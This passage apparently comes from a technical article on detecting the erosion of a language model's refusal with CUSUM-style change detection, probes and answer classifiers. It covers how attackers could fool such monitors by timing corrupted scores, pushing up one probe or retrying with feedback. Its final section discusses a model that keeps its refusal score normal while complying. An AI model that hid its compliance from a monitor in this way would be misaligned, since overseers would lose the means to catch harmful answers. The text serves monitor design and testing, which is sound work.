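Robust design can also limit the influence of a few extreme scores. With the increment 1.5 − x, a single logit of 10 would subtract 8.5 from the sum and erase most of the accumulated evidence. Unnikrishnan and colleagues considered a case where each score has a 5% chance of coming from an arbitrary distribution. The best rule for this case clips the increments, to between about −0.95 and 0.95 in the running example. When no scores were corrupted, clipping raised the delay from about 10.5 to 15.1 steps. Designing for 0.5% corruption instead raised it only to 11.3. The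 theorem assumes that corrupted scores occur at random, but an attacker might be able to time them.

An attacker could also vary the drop from step to step. The extension by Hou and colleagues covers this if the change at every step is at least as easy to detect as a least favourable change specified for that step, so the developer still has to know how weak the change can be.

### Shorter traces and several signals

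A cap on trace length limits how long a hidden change can last. Huang and colleagues describe a square-root law for tests of fixed length, under which a sender can hide at most on the order of √n bits in n uses of a noisy channel. By the same reasoning, the largest per-step drop that can stay hidden throughout a trace of n steps shrinks like 1/√n, so the total hidden drop grows like √n. Cutting the cap from 20,000 steps to 200 would reduce that total tenfold.

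A shorter cap also permits a lower threshold. In the running example, with a constant threshold and a 1% limit on false alarms, reducing the cap from 32,000 steps to 2,000 shortens the detection delay from about 30 steps to 24. But a shorter cap also gives the monitor less evidence of weak changes. With 1% false alarms, a single test of the whole trace would detect a drop of 0.1 that lasts throughout in 98% of 2,000-step traces but only 18% of 200-step traces. The cap would also cut off legitimate reasoning on hard problems, and it would not stop a short attack that needs only one answer.

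Monitoring several signals can provide more evidence per step. If the signals are independent, their information rates add up, so four signals that each drop by 0.5 are as informative as one that drops by 1. *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of Transient Adversarial Attacks* (2022) applies this idea to a monitoring system with many sensors and an adversary who alters their readings. Probes on the same activations are unlikely to be independent. If every pair of four equally good probes has a noise correlation of 0.5, the four together provide only 1.6 times as much information as one.

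Adding up the signals also lets an attacker weaken the detector by manipulating just one of them. *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (2013) shows that one compromised sensor is enough to degrade CUSUM significantly. If three refusal scores fall and the attacker can push the fourth up far enough, the detector's total may not rise.

*Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection* (2016) describes a voting rule that avoids this. Each of K sensors has its own CUSUM, and the alarm goes off when L of them are above a common threshold at the same time. With K = 4 and L = 2, an attacker who silences two probes can't prevent an alarm if the other two still respond, and one faulty probe can't cause an alarm alone. However, the detector has to wait for a second probe's CUSUM to cross the threshold. Setting L = 1 removes this wait, but any of the four probes can then cause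 a false alarm, so keeping the same false alarm rate requires up to 1.4 nats more evidence, or about three extra steps in the example.

Reading every signal at every step may also take too much compute. In *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model*, Lubenia and Banerjee (2026) let the monitor choose one measurement at a time, with a limit on how often it uses each before the change. Their rule uses least favourable distributions and is optimal to first order in the worst case as false alarms become rare. A refusal monitor could usually run a probe that needs little compute and occasionally run one that needs more, provided both have a known minimum response to erosion.

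### Checking the answer

A check on the answer can catch harm even if the refusal signal never changed. The exchange classifier tested by Cunningham and colleagues evaluates the answer in batches of tokens as the model generates it, together with the rest of the conversation. The conversation matters because an answer can look harmless without the request that produced it.

In tests by people paid to find weaknesses, an older system with separate classifiers for input and output had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries. The exchange classifier had two in 226,000. Its failure rate was about half that of the older system, but the counts are small. If both systems had the same true rate and the queries were independent, the exchange classifier would do at least this well about a quarter of the time. The two systems also protected different Claude models.

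The exchange classifier took about 50% more computation than the older system. Screening with a smaller classifier first, along with more efficient models and software, later cut the exchange classifier's computation by a factor of 5.4. Holding back the answer until the check finishes also makes the user wait, and the check adds false alarms. But the delay makes a slow CUSUM alarm matter less, because the harmful answer hasn't reached the user yet.

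A detector can also check the prompt, which doesn't require the refusal signal to change. SALO, for instance, looks for refusal patterns that later reasoning can't erase. But a prompt check can't show whether the model went on to comply, so it would work best for choosing which answers to examine more closely.

### Replayed attacks and adaptive attackers

Robustness tests often replay attacks that succeeded against the model without the monitor. The Iris Cyber Probe's low rate of missed attacks comes from such a test. A replay tests whether the monitor recognises attacks by people who weren't trying to avoid it. An adaptive attacker sees whether an attempt raised an alarm and adjusts the next one.

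Repeated attempts alone can greatly raise an attacker's chance of success. If a monitor misses 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker has a 50% chance of at least one success after 69 attempts and a 95% chance after about 300. An attacker who gets feedback may need far fewer. The attacker might see only whether the system blocked the answer, or might also have the probe's score or the weights of the model and the probe. A detector shown to be robust against attackers with one level of access may not be robust against those with more.

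*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tests its probes separately on existing jailbreaks and on automated red teaming, where software searches for attacks. The paper acknowledges that its techniques don't significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

Cunningham and colleagues let people attack complete systems for many hours, which is a more demanding test than a replay, but the outcome still depended on who was attacking. No participant in the paid programme found a single method that got detailed answers to all the target questions from the first two-stage system, but experts outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

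Attacks that evade a monitor can also make the model's answers worse. Two attacks that evaded the older classifiers reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. An adaptive test of CUSUM should therefore check whether the answers are still useful, as well as how many harmful traces escape an alarm after a given number of attempts. The test must hold the false-alarm rate fixed, because a monitor can always catch more attacks by interrupting more legitimate users.

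The theory can guide such a test but can't replace it. In *Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria*, Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán treat attacker and defender as opponents in a zero-sum game and derive attacks with the best trade-off between impact and detectability. The attacker there corrupts a public signal that players use to choose their strategies. An attacker of a language model controls a prompt instead, and nobody knows which distributions of refusal scores a prompt can produce.

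### When the model itself avoids detection

A model that tried to hide a loss of refusal might have more control over the score than a user, because the model produces the activations and a user can influence them only through what the model reads. The model would need some information about the monitor and the ability to keep the score normal while reasoning towards a harmful answer. A persistent user could learn from earlier alarms, but the model usually wouldn't, because its weights don't change between conversations.

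Training could supply the missing feedback. If a developer penalises a model whenever the monitor raises an alarm, the model may learn to refuse more reliably. It may also learn to comply while keeping its refusal score high, since both reduce the penalty. This can happen without any intention to deceive. Leaving the monitor's scores out of training removes that pressure but gives up a possible training signal. A second probe that is not used in training could help show whether the first has stopped working.

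The model also generates the traces used for calibration. If its scores on safe requests became more erratic, the developer would have to raise the threshold to keep the same false-alarm rate, which would lengthen the detection delay. The false-alarm guarantee would still hold, so checking only the false-alarm rate wouldn't reveal the problem.

Replaying users' attacks can't test the monitor against an attacker who knows how it works. A closer test would be to train a copy of the model to comply with harmful requests without triggering the monitor, then measure how well probes and answer checks not used in the training detect that compliance. If the copy kept its refusal score at the normal level, CUSUM would have no change to detect, and only the other checks could catch the harmful answer.
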